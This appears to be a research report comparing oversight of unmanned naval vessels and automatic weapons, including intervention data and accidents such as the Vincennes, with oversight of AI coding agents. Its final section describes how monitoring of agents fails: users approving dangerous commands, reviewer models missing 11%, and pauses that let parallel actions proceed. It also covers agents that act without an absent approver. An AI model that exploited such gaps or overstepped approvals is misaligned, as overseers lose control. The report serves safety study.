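In the standard definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, situation awareness is perceiving what is around the vessel, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can fail at any of these. In the ferry experiment, someone might have seen the second boat on the screen without realising that the ferry had just stopped in front of it.

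The best evidence that remote operators lose situation awareness is that they took over late when they had no warning, but this evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues also interviewed participants about whether they had noticed the danger beforehand. Their answers were not significantly linked to the number of ferries, the time available or anything else the researchers varied. Either awareness did not differ much between the groups or, as the researchers suspect, interviews are a poor way to measure it. Supervising several vessels is not the only cause of lost awareness, since the inattentive observers in Baltimore had only one boat to follow.

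Automation bias is the tendency to trust what an automated system reports or recommends over other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm went off, or to follow bad advice when their own eyes or instruments contradict it.

The classic case at sea is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose GPS antenna cable came loose in June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from heading and speed, ignoring wind and current, and the autopilot steered by those estimates. The officers did not notice for about 34 hours. They had a second, independent positioning system that was working, but they did not compare the two. When the radar showed a buoy roughly where they expected one, an officer mistook it for the right buoy. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The NTSB named overreliance on the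 automated bridge system as one of the causes.

Those officers had windows, radar and plenty of time. A remote operator depends on what the vessel sends, so if the vessel's calculated position is wrong, every station display that uses it will be wrong too. An operator supervising six vessels also has less time to cross-check each one.

The ferry experiment cannot show how common this bias is among remote operators, because taking over was the right response to the danger every time. A participant who distrusted the software completely would have done very well. Measuring automation bias also requires cases in which the software's plan is good and the operator should leave it alone. Needless takeovers are a serious problem when one person supervises several vessels, because each takeover takes time that another vessel may need.

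### Alarms and explanations

Of all the remedies, a good warning has the clearest experimental support. In the ferry experiment, it raised the share of takeovers made within 20 seconds from 75% to 100% with one ferry, and from none to 75% with three. But a warning cannot help with a danger that the vessel's software has not detected, and it can be easy to miss even when the software does detect the problem. When a loose cable cut off the signal on the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver detected the loss, but its alarm sounded for about a second and its display then showed only a small abbreviation.

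Real alarms are often not much better. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, captains recalled their most stressful calls to the bridge. They rated the automatic alarms and messages as effective in 18 of 37 cases and ineffective in 11, while they rated the handover from the officer on watch as effective in 27 and ineffective in only one. An officer can explain what is wrong, what they have already tried and how urgent it is, while an alarm may show only that a value has passed a limit. An operator supervising many vessels also needs the software to rank alarms by urgency. If 24 go off at once, the boat nearest the rocks should be at the top of the list.

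Having the vessel explain what it intends to do is a popular idea, but it has much less evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies of remote and autonomous ships, propose an untested design framework. It includes displays that show the vessel's plan, its reasons and the collision rule it is applying, and software that estimates how busy the operator is and adjusts the amount of detail to match.

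Christensen and colleagues interviewed operators after five short trials with a real vessel. The operators wanted to always see who or what was in control. They preferred very short texts, and hazards marked directly in the camera picture so they didn't have to keep switching between camera and map. Designers can use these preferences, but five trials of a single scenario cannot establish that explanations make takeovers faster or safer. A fluent explanation of a bad plan might even worsen automation bias.

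### Ratios and watch teams

A limit on the number of vessels per operator is easy to write down and enforce. The ferry experiment supports some limit, since people did worse with three vessels than with one, but nobody has found the number at which supervision stops being safe. There probably isn't a single number, because one person might manage six vessels in the middle of an ocean but struggle with one in a busy harbour.

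A better rule would start from the time available. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk assessment tool, developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency, that works roughly this way. The tool identifies the scenarios in which the remote centre has to intervene and the information the centre would need. Analysts then judge whether intervening would be effective, given how fast the operators can respond and how much else they have to do. A navy could use the same approach to let one operator watch six vessels offshore, but require a separate operator for each vessel approaching a port or strait.

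Working in teams can also shorten the wait. In the queueing model above, a vessel waits 45 seconds on average when one operator supervises three vessels. If two operators share six vessels, and whoever is free takes the next problem, the average wait falls to 17 seconds. But the operator who responds may know little about that vessel, which makes the intervention longer. If sharing raised the average intervention from two minutes to three, the average wait would be about 49 seconds, slightly longer than without sharing.

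A team can instead specialise, with one person watching all the vessels and others ready to steer whichever one needs it. The watcher could brief the person taking over much as an officer briefs a captain. The captains in the survey found such briefings more useful than alarms. The ferry experiment tested people working alone, so it provides no evidence on whether this works. Teams don't solve the problem of a mass outage unless the navy can call in more people within minutes.

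### A manoeuvre that buys time

The remaining option is for the vessel to make itself safer while it waits for a person. Time had the largest effect in the ferry experiment, so a manoeuvre that gave participants 60 seconds instead of 20 would have helped them more than any change to their screens. This also works for 24 boats at once, because each boat manoeuvres independently.

But the right manoeuvre depends on the danger, and in the ferry experiment stopping caused the trouble. Christensen and colleagues tried vision-language models as a fallback, meant to choose between holding position and following one of up to 15 short paths. Their tests used 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: a flag warning of divers, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The fires and signs were AI-generated additions to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the options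 for each scene.

The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, picked an option that most raters found acceptable in 68% of the scenes and took about 16 seconds. A faster setting of the same model took about 7 seconds and scored 60%. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the path farthest to starboard in 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 scenes, and the best model's lead over the starboard rule is seven scenes. Most of the models' mistakes came from missing small things, such as a distant swimmer or the divers' flag. The models were also better at describing a sensible response than at picking the path that matched it.

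In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choice took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute at one knot, while keeping on course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The system worked in all five trials on the water, but those used a slower model that needed about 30 seconds. The researchers also triggered the alert by hand, so they did not test whether the vessel would detect the hazard by itself.

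The method's main weakness is that it is slow. If a collision is 20 seconds away, a model that takes 16 seconds to decide leaves 4 seconds to act, and a vessel travelling at one knot moves two metres in that time. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. For now the method suits hazards that develop over a minute or more, and ordinary collision avoidance has to handle those that develop faster.

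The Dutch research institute MARIN reached a stricter conclusion about remotely controlled ships on inland waterways, where it considers a total loss of the data connection a critical risk. MARIN wants a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track. The formula gives a similar result, since a vessel that cannot operate unattended at all has a neglect time of zero, which means one person can supervise only one such vessel.

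## Which control arrangements have held up in use?

Four tests help to compare the five main ways of controlling an unmanned vessel. Does the arrangement keep working when the link fails? Can a person stop a wrong act in time? Can a navy run many vessels this way without a matching number of people? Does the evidence come from operations, or only from trials? None of the five passes all four tests.

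| Arrangement | When the link fails | Stopping a wrong act | Scale | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous remote control | Control ends | Yes, while video and commands get through | Poor, about one pilot per boat | Strong, from combat | Works where the link holds |
| Supervised autonomy for navigation | The vessel steers on, unsupervised | Usually in open water, often too late in traffic | Unproven beyond one vessel per person | Moderate, mostly trials | Works in open water and fair weather |
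| Pre-authorised missions | The mission continues | No, beyond limits set in advance | Good | Moderate for surveys, weak for attacks | Suits fixed tasks in empty water |
| Automatic weapons with a human veto | Hardly tested, since the crew is aboard | Sometimes, within seconds | Poor, needs a crew on each ship | Strong, but only from crewed ships | Works for close defence, with serious accidents |
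| Autonomy with a safety crew aboard | The crew takes over | Yes, if the crew is paying attention | None | Good, from trials | Suits testing |

Remote control has the best record in combat, because operators steering by hand have sunk Russian warships. It has also been useful in the Persian Gulf. *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels* (Servello, 2026), an opinion piece, cites surveillance by small boats and the rescue of two helicopter crew members in June, and argues that the US Navy should now make such work routine. But the best-documented successes all relied on a link that an enemy had failed to jam, at least until the end. When jamming worked near Sevastopol in June 2026, the operators lost every boat in the group.

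### The American prototypes

Supervised autonomy has a longer and better-measured record, most of it from US Navy prototypes. Engineers converted two of the Overlord vessels, Nomad and Ranger, from ordinary crewed ships, according to Galdorisi in *The Broadening Global Effort to Accelerate Unmanned Maritime Systems Development*. Sea Hunter and Seahawk are purpose-built and have no running water or toilets.

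Four unmanned US Navy vessels took part in RIMPAC 2022, a large multinational exercise around Hawaii. C4ISRNET's *US Navy injects first of kind unmanned experiments into multinational exercise* (2022) reports that staff in California controlled Nomad and Ranger, while Sea Hunter and Seahawk each worked with a destroyer. The commander of the Navy's USV division said the navigation software was "meeting our requirements" but declined to discuss operational lessons, according to Defense One's *Robot Ships Debut at RIMPAC* (2022).

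Sailors apparently liked the vessels. Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *After RIMPAC, sailor feedback shows evolving view of unmanned vessels* (2022) said that crews talked about what the vessels could carry, not how they were controlled. Galdorisi notes that one official also said the sailors weren't worried about the vessels running into something. This is weak evidence of safety, because it reached the public through the office responsible for the vessels and because a lack of worry can also come from trusting an automated system too much.

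The Navy published more useful figures in 2024. Captain Scot Searles, who managed its unmanned maritime programmes, said the prototypes had collected nearly 10,000 hours of autonomy data over two years and travelled more than 100,000 nautical miles under autonomous control without a collision. Valenti (2024), in *SAS 2024*, reports these figures and breaks down how often people had to step in during one long exercise, Integrated Battle Problem 23.2.

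That exercise ran from August 2023 to January 2024. Four vessels (Mariner, Ranger, Seahawk and Sea Hunter) sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles across the Pacific, "navigated primarily by autonomous systems", according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). People intervened 157 times, or once every 28 hours, which implies about 4,400 hours at sea.

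Searles set aside 109 of these interventions because they concerned government-supplied communications equipment or the operators' convenience, such as wanting to go faster. Seventeen of the other 48 concerned sensing and perception, and nine of those involved doubts about the software's choice of manoeuvre. *Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024) attributes another 11 to the hull and machinery, three to weather and three to causes nobody could classify, which leaves 14 unexplained.

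| Interventions counted | Number | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 157 | 28 hours |
| Excluding communications equipment and convenience | 48 | 4 days |
| Sensing and perception | 17 | 11 days |
| Doubts about a manoeuvre | 9 | 20 days |
| Hull and machinery | 11 | 17 days |

Searles reported an average of one autonomy intervention every four days, or about one every 12 days in good weather. The four-day figure seems to include the 11 mechanical problems, so it slightly understates the software's reliability. The 12-day figure overstates it by leaving out cases in which the vessels chased false contacts in bad weather, and Valenti objects that a navy can't choose its weather. Many industry experts say that current software still has trouble telling whitecaps from real obstacles, and most don't expect such vessels to work in anything rougher than sea state 3, when scattered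 whitecaps begin to appear.

### What zero collisions can show

Even under perfect conditions, 10,000 hours would be a short record. If something has not happened in *n* hours, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per hour (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For the prototypes, that is about one collision every 3,300 hours. The Navy aimed to buy about 30 medium USVs in its first purchase. If each spent half the year at sea, together they would sail about 131,000 hours a year, and up to 39 collisions a year would be consistent with the prototypes' collision-free record. The real number is probably much lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

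The software and its supervisors also produced this record together. Nobody knows what would have happened if the supervisors had let the nine doubtful manoeuvres go ahead. If just one had ended in a collision, the software without supervisors would have averaged one collision every 4,400 hours in that exercise.

It is unclear how many of those supervisors were aboard. Valenti writes that a crew rode on the vessels during the tests to monitor them and intervene. But the commander of the USV division said that nobody was aboard Sea Hunter or Seahawk during the exercise, except when they entered or left port (DefenseScoop, *Navy's robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific*, 2024). Mariner and Ranger did carry small crews. So roughly half the fleet crossed an ocean with nobody aboard, which is more impressive than descriptions of these trials usually suggest. The Navy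 has not reported the interventions separately for each pair, which would help show how much the crews mattered.

The 109 interventions that Searles set aside deserve more attention. Some involved reloading encryption keys or restoring lost synchronisation. A control station and a vessel encrypt their messages with matching keys, and if they lose synchronisation, the radio still works but neither side can read what arrives, so the control link is effectively lost. If half of the 109 were of this kind, the vessels would have needed help with communications about every three and a half days, slightly more often than with everything in the Navy's list of 48. The equipment may not be part of the autonomy software, but supervision depends on it, and an uncrewed vessel has nobody to reload the keys.

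The exercise also tested transferring control between locations and how many people this takes. The division's commander called the feedback very good, but the Navy hasn't published the numbers. None of the accounts mentions deliberate jamming.

### Engines

A blocked fuel filter can also leave a vessel in need of rescue. Concerned about such failures, Congress required a 720-hour test of the power plant before the Navy's large USV could enter formal development. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys ships, reported that a diesel generator ran for 720 hours without human intervention or maintenance. In December 2024, the Navy completed the last of these tests on an engine system, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024).

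That is 30 days of continuous running. In the Pacific exercise, people dealt with a hull or machinery problem once every 17 days on average. If such problems occur at random, only about one vessel in six would finish a 30-day voyage without one. The prototypes were older than the engines in the later tests, so newer vessels may do better. But a ship also depends on pumps, cooling systems, steering gear and wiring, and a failure in any of them can leave it adrift.

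In 2024, Searles said the Navy was still developing software to monitor the machinery's condition, a job watchkeepers do on a crewed ship.

### Safety crews

Keeping a crew aboard is the only one of the five arrangements that clearly passes both the link test and the stopping test. The crew can see out of the window, hear a change in the engine's sound and take the wheel without a radio. In the Pacific exercise, vessel masters disabled their vessels 13 times. Searles said that human captains can be over-cautious and that fewer than half of these cases involved "actual concerns". Valenti replies that the crews were doing their job.

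Valenti has the better argument. Stopping a vessel unnecessarily in the middle of the Pacific delays it by a few minutes, while failing to stop it before a collision could kill people. A careful master should therefore accept many false alarms for each real one. These masters had about one for each, which suggests they were not especially nervous.

A safety crew helps only if it pays attention, as the collision with a rowing boat in Baltimore showed. Having a crew aboard also defeats the purpose of an unmanned vessel, since the designers have to provide bunks, food and lifeboats, and the sailors are exposed to attack. The Navy is moving away from safety crews. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy planned to take over the NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship) vessel from the Pentagon's research agency in fiscal 2026.

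Safety crews are therefore useful for testing a vessel, but trials with a crew aboard are a poor guide to how it will perform without one. In a sound trial, testers would record every intervention, then replay each one in simulation to estimate what the software would have done by itself. The Navy may already do this, but it has not published any results.

### The first deployment of a medium USV

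On 14 October 2026, acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group had deployed six days earlier with a medium USV, the first strike group to do so. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not identify the vessel. It was almost certainly Seahawk. Its maker, Leidos (2026), said on 8 September that the vessel was operating with the group, and the Navy had moved it from an experimental role to the operational fleet in April (Eshleman, 2026, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*).

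Leidos says that Seahawk can steer around restricted areas by itself, and that all the vessels using Leidos's software have together logged 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of autonomous operation. That summer, Sea Hunter traveled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego autonomously. At the average speed of the 2023–24 exercise, the trip would take about eight days, and at the earlier intervention rate we would expect two interventions in that time. Leidos doesn't mention whether there were any.

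The deployment is a real operation, so it is better evidence than another exercise. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, said beforehand that everything before it had been "a matter of testing", according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. He expected the Navy to learn how reliably it could communicate with Seahawk, and whether to keep it close to the other ships or send it over the horizon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and could be left behind.

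By early December, the Navy had published nothing about how Seahawk had performed. When results appear, their meaning will depend heavily on how far Seahawk was from the crewed ships. A vessel that stays in sight of a destroyer has a short radio link that is hard to jam, and sailors can reach it in a small boat. Success under those conditions would be weak evidence about a vessel patrolling alone a thousand miles away.

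The Navy is buying much faster than it is collecting evidence. Its fleet of small USVs grew from four to hundreds during 2025, a Navy captain said in Defense News' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*. It plans to have about 70 medium USVs, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). If 35 of them were at sea at once and needed help as often as the prototypes did, people would have to intervene about 30 times a day. The House Armed Services Committee seems somewhat concerned too. Its draft of the annual defence bill would make the Navy confirm that it had worked out how to use such vessels before accepting one, Breaking Defense reports.

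### Patrols in Singapore and mine hunting

Singapore's patrol USVs have been in routine service for almost two years, in much heavier traffic than the American prototypes encountered in the open Pacific. Software from the country's Defence Science and Technology Agency steers the boats around other ships while operators supervise, and the boats carry a remotely controlled machine gun. The Singapore Strait is small, close to the control stations and free of enemy jamming, so the link between boats and operators is close to the best a navy could expect.

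It is encouraging that no serious collision has become public, but Singapore does not appear to have published how many hours the boats have sailed, how often operators take over, or how often the link drops. Without those figures, nobody outside its navy can tell whether the software or the operators are handling the traffic.

Mine hunting suits supervised autonomy better than almost any other naval job. The boat tows a sonar slowly along parallel tracks, usually in water that other ships are avoiding. People examine the sonar images and decide which objects might be mines, and a separate device destroys the ones they choose. Hardly any step is urgent. If the link fails, the boat can stop or finish its track, and the main effect is a delay.

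Navies now rely on such systems. The United States decommissioned its only four minesweepers in the Middle East in 2025, according to *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (Ceder, 2026), and Cao said in October that the Navy had used unmanned underwater vehicles to clear mines near the Strait of Hormuz. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Britain sent a new underwater mine-disposal system to sea aboard the support ship *Lyme Bay* while it and France planned a multinational clearance operation. These decisions show that navies either trust the equipment or have little else to send, but they aren't evidence of how well it works.

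The most detailed official results are bad, and concern an older American craft, the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, a semi-submersible that towed a mine-hunting sonar. When the Navy tested it in 2015, the Pentagon's operational testing office found that it ran for only about 20 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 75. At that rate, about 40% of ten-hour trips would end in a breakdown. The ship's crew also had frequent trouble establishing and maintaining contact with the vehicle. The Navy abandoned it the next year and turned to a more conventional USV. Even when a task is ideal for autonomy, the vehicle and its radio link can be unreliable.

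### Missions approved in advance

Underwater vehicles provide the best evidence for pre-authorised missions. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a survey vehicle is out of contact for most of every dive. Its operators approve a track, a depth and a time to surface beforehand, and they do not treat the loss of contact as an emergency because the plan allows for it. American forces used small vehicles of this kind to search for mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003, and many navies now use them routinely.

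These missions succeed partly because little can go wrong. The vehicle is slow and usually unarmed, and there is hardly any traffic at the depths where it works. A failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, though the owner may lose the vehicle, as the United States appears to have lost a malfunctioning drone near Hormuz in September.

There is much less evidence from surface vessels. Sea Hunter's run from Hawaii may have been close to a pre-authorised mission, but people could presumably reach it throughout. The American strike on Bandar Abbas may also have been pre-authorised. At Constanța, the self-destruct timer worked as people had set it, but by then the boat was in a port. Pre-authorisation passes the link test because people give up the ability to stop a mistake, so they have to rely entirely on limits on area, time and targets in place of a supervisor.

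Having vessels follow a preset plan without an operator watching scales better than any other arrangement, because one operator can launch many vessels. However, any error in the plan is repeated on every vessel that follows it.

### Guns and missiles that fire unless someone stops them

The longest record of a human veto at sea comes from crewed warships. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980 to shoot down missiles at the last moment. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, links a ship's main radar, computers and missiles, and can defend a whole group of ships.

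Both can run at several levels of automation. Public descriptions use different names for the Aegis modes, but they amount to the following:

| Mode | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Does not fire | Has to change the mode first |
| Manual | Detects and tracks targets | Chooses a target and orders fire |
| Semi-automatic | Ranks threats and prepares to fire | Approves each engagement |
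| Automatic | Fires at anything that meets its rules | Can order it to stop |

Officers write the rules for Aegis beforehand, for instance to engage anything that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed and does not identify itself as friendly. A separate switch can block all missile launches. Phalanx evaluates targets mainly by their speed and course, and its crew can press a hold-fire button.

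The case for automatic fire is clearest with the Phalanx gun. A typical anti-ship missile flies at about 300 metres a second, and the gun is effective to roughly 1,500 metres, so it has about five seconds to stop the missile. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby and never fired. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

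The same speed makes the veto weak. Early versions of the gun fired 50 rounds a second, so if a sailor took one second to press the button, the gun fired 50 rounds in that time.

### The Phalanx accidents

In October 1989, the amphibious ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.

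In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles toward the battleship USS *Missouri*. The battleship launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS *Jarrett*, a few miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun misidentified the chaff as a threat and fired. Four rounds hit *Missouri* without seriously hurting anyone.

In June 1996, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* for gunnery practice. The ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the officer in charge had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

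In each case the gun worked much as its designers intended, but its rules did not cover a falling drone, friendly chaff, or the difference between a target and the aircraft towing it. People could have prevented all three accidents beforehand by keeping other ships out of the line of fire, choosing a different mode or waiting a few seconds longer, but the veto was of little use once the gun was firing.

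Phalanx had three accidents in seven years across hundreds of ships, but it spent relatively few hours free to fire by itself, because crews usually leave it in standby or manual unless they expect an attack. Nobody has published the number of hours, so the accident rate can't be calculated.

### The *Vincennes*

The worst error involving these systems was a human decision. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain approved the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people aboard.

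The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain it was descending toward the ship, and one reported a military signal, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Investigators attributed the errors to stress and to crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. They had reason to expect one, since *Stark* had been hit the year before and they were already in a gun battle.

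The system's design may have contributed. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the network kept only one. According to a later explanation, the network then gave the discarded number to a distant aircraft that, unlike the airliner, was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was nearby, later said that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat. A person could evidently reach the right answer in the time available, but human approval did not guarantee it.

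An Aegis crew made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew members ejected.

The Phalanx accidents and the *Vincennes* shootdown suggest different remedies. Nobody can supervise each burst from a gun that fires within seconds, so it needs tight rules and clear space around it. A crew with minutes to decide needs displays that make contrary evidence hard to miss and, ideally, a second opinion from someone who isn't under attack.

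This record is the strongest of the five, with more than 40 years of operations including combat, but every ship had a crew. The officer with the veto was connected to the weapon by cable, so an enemy could not jam the connection. The officer also knew from experience what was happening around the ship. On a USV, a one-second delay in each direction would use up two of the five seconds that Phalanx has. If the link failed, the gun would have to stop firing or continue without a veto, and neither option has a comparable public record.

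## Which naval practices carry over to overseeing AI agents?

An AI agent's model works through a task by choosing one action at a time, such as running a command or sending a message. A program around the model, often called a framework, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. The best-studied agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software, so much of the evidence on oversight comes from programmers.

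### How people oversee agents today

Permissions determine which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. An approval request pauses the agent until someone agrees to a particular step. Logs record what the agent did. Monitoring means a person or another program watches for trouble while the agent works, and interruption means stopping or redirecting the agent. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed a ledger of actions that users could check and a shutdown that the agent could not block.

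A coding agent's approval settings correspond closely to having a person in or on the loop. According to OpenAI, Codex can be set to ask for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer), or never to ask. With the last setting, a person is on the loop only if they are watching the agent work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step (in the loop) to supervising and intervening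 when needed (on the loop). The extra interruptions suggest that many still watch the agent, though users who let it run freely also have more reasons to interrupt.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and it could not detect safeguards outside the data it received. Other kinds of agent may get less supervision. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 prominent agents, finds that those operating a web browser work with limited intervention during a task.

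A human can be involved in overseeing an agent and still check very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual steps but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most of the steps are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

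The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But the decline over a session resembles the automation bias of ship operators, and it is a reason not to ask for approval more often than necessary.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that reviews risky steps in place of the user. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not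 work, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions.

The six practices below all have naval versions, but people who write about AI agents mostly drew them from other fields, such as computer security. This report infers the match with naval practice from similar designs, and those writers have not tested the parallels.

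### A fallback for an absent overseer

Unlike a vessel's communication link, an AI agent's link to its overseer usually works, but the overseer may be asleep or in a meeting. A heartbeat (a regular signal confirming that the link is up) would not reveal this, because a laptop can keep sending messages after its owner has left. The closer equivalent for agents is a deadline on each approval request, with a planned response if nobody answers.

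*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design in which each request for human approval has a deadline. If the deadline passes, the system follows a safe default that was set in advance by policy. Products in use have simpler versions of this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the model and prompts the user after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it cannot prompt a user, the software ends the process.

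OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit in Codex. Codex also distinguishes a refusal from a review that timed out, and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. A timeout does not prove the action safe either. One test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) involves an urgent task whose approver is unavailable. The agent may gather evidence, prepare a plan or alert someone, but it fails if it makes the decision itself.

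These designs show that developers have thought about what happens when the human overseer is absent, but they are not evidence that the fallbacks work well. Neither company's account includes data on how often a forced stop left a task in a bad state. Ending a process is the software equivalent of a vessel stopping and drifting, and whether it is safe depends on what the agent had half finished.

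### Halfway through a database

Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records from a company's old database to a new one at 1,000 records a second, which should take 2 hours and 47 minutes. At 2 a.m., with five million records moved, it finds 40,000 whose birth dates the new database rejects. The agent needs approval to convert the dates, because that would alter customer data, and to switch the website to the new database, but nobody answers until 9 a.m.

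What the agent should do depends on the design of the database move. In a bad design, the agent saves space by deleting each batch from the old database after copying it. The website still reads the old database, so half the customers cannot log in. The company had accepted a few hours of this at night, but not a whole morning. In a better design, the agent deletes nothing. The website keeps using the old database until it switches to the copy in one step at the end, and a log records every change customers make in the meantime so the agent can apply it to the copy.

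| Response at 2 a.m. | Each batch deleted after copying | Old database kept until the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Five million customers stay locked out until someone acts | No customer notices, and the agent can resume from the last recorded batch |
| Undo | Takes about 83 minutes, if the agent may write to the old database | Safe, but throws away 83 minutes of copying |
| Continue within limits | Locks out nearly everyone by 3:23 a.m. | Copies all but the 40,000 records by 3:23 a.m. and leaves the switch for the morning |
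| Wait | Same lockout, with the agent's access open all night | Safe while the log of changes lasts |

With the bad design, undoing is probably the least harmful choice, but it may not restore the original state. A customer who could not log in at 1 a.m. might have opened a second account, and copying the old records back would not remove it. With the better design, all four responses are tolerable, and continuing saves the most time.

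Even then, the agent can wait only so long, and the limit is easy to miss. If customers make 10,000 changes an hour, the log holds 70,000 by 9 a.m., and the agent can apply them in about 12 minutes at 100 a second. But if the company keeps the log for only six hours, some of the changes will have been deleted and the agent may have to copy everything again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that during long tasks the agent pause, notify a person by email or chat, and resume after approval, but someone still has to work out how long the task can safely stay paused.

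Switching to the new database also removes the safe stop. Once customers are placing orders there, going back to the old database loses those orders unless the designer has arranged to copy them back. An agent also can't create a safe stopping point if it has already deleted the records needed for one. The company should therefore schedule the switch for a time when people are at work, not for 2 a.m.

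*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends building in reversibility. It cites a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions into groups that a person can reverse together. This suits database records and files, but not an email, a payment or anything else that has left the company's control.

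A stop also has to halt every branch of an agent's work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that had requested approval, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding. In the bad design above, one branch could be waiting for an answer about birth dates while another kept deleting customer records.

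Khan found related faults in some of the frameworks. Steps the agent had finished before a pause ran again when it resumed, and actions took effect after a user had cancelled the run or a time limit had passed. When real models drove the unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks from a standard benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time and this fault did not appear. It is therefore hard to say how often the fault causes harm in practice, but a company can easily test for it before relying on the pause.

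### Authority that expires

An order to attack should expire after a set time, and so should an AI agent's permission to change a database. In software, the equivalent is a credential (a digital key to an account or system) that works for a few hours, or an approval that covers one action.

An AI agent's permissions can be limited to a single action or task. If a user overrules Codex's reviewer, the approval covers only that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it. The Singapore Consensus describes short-lived credentials for agents that exist only for one task, and methods for an agent to prove its identity and what a particular user has allowed it to do.

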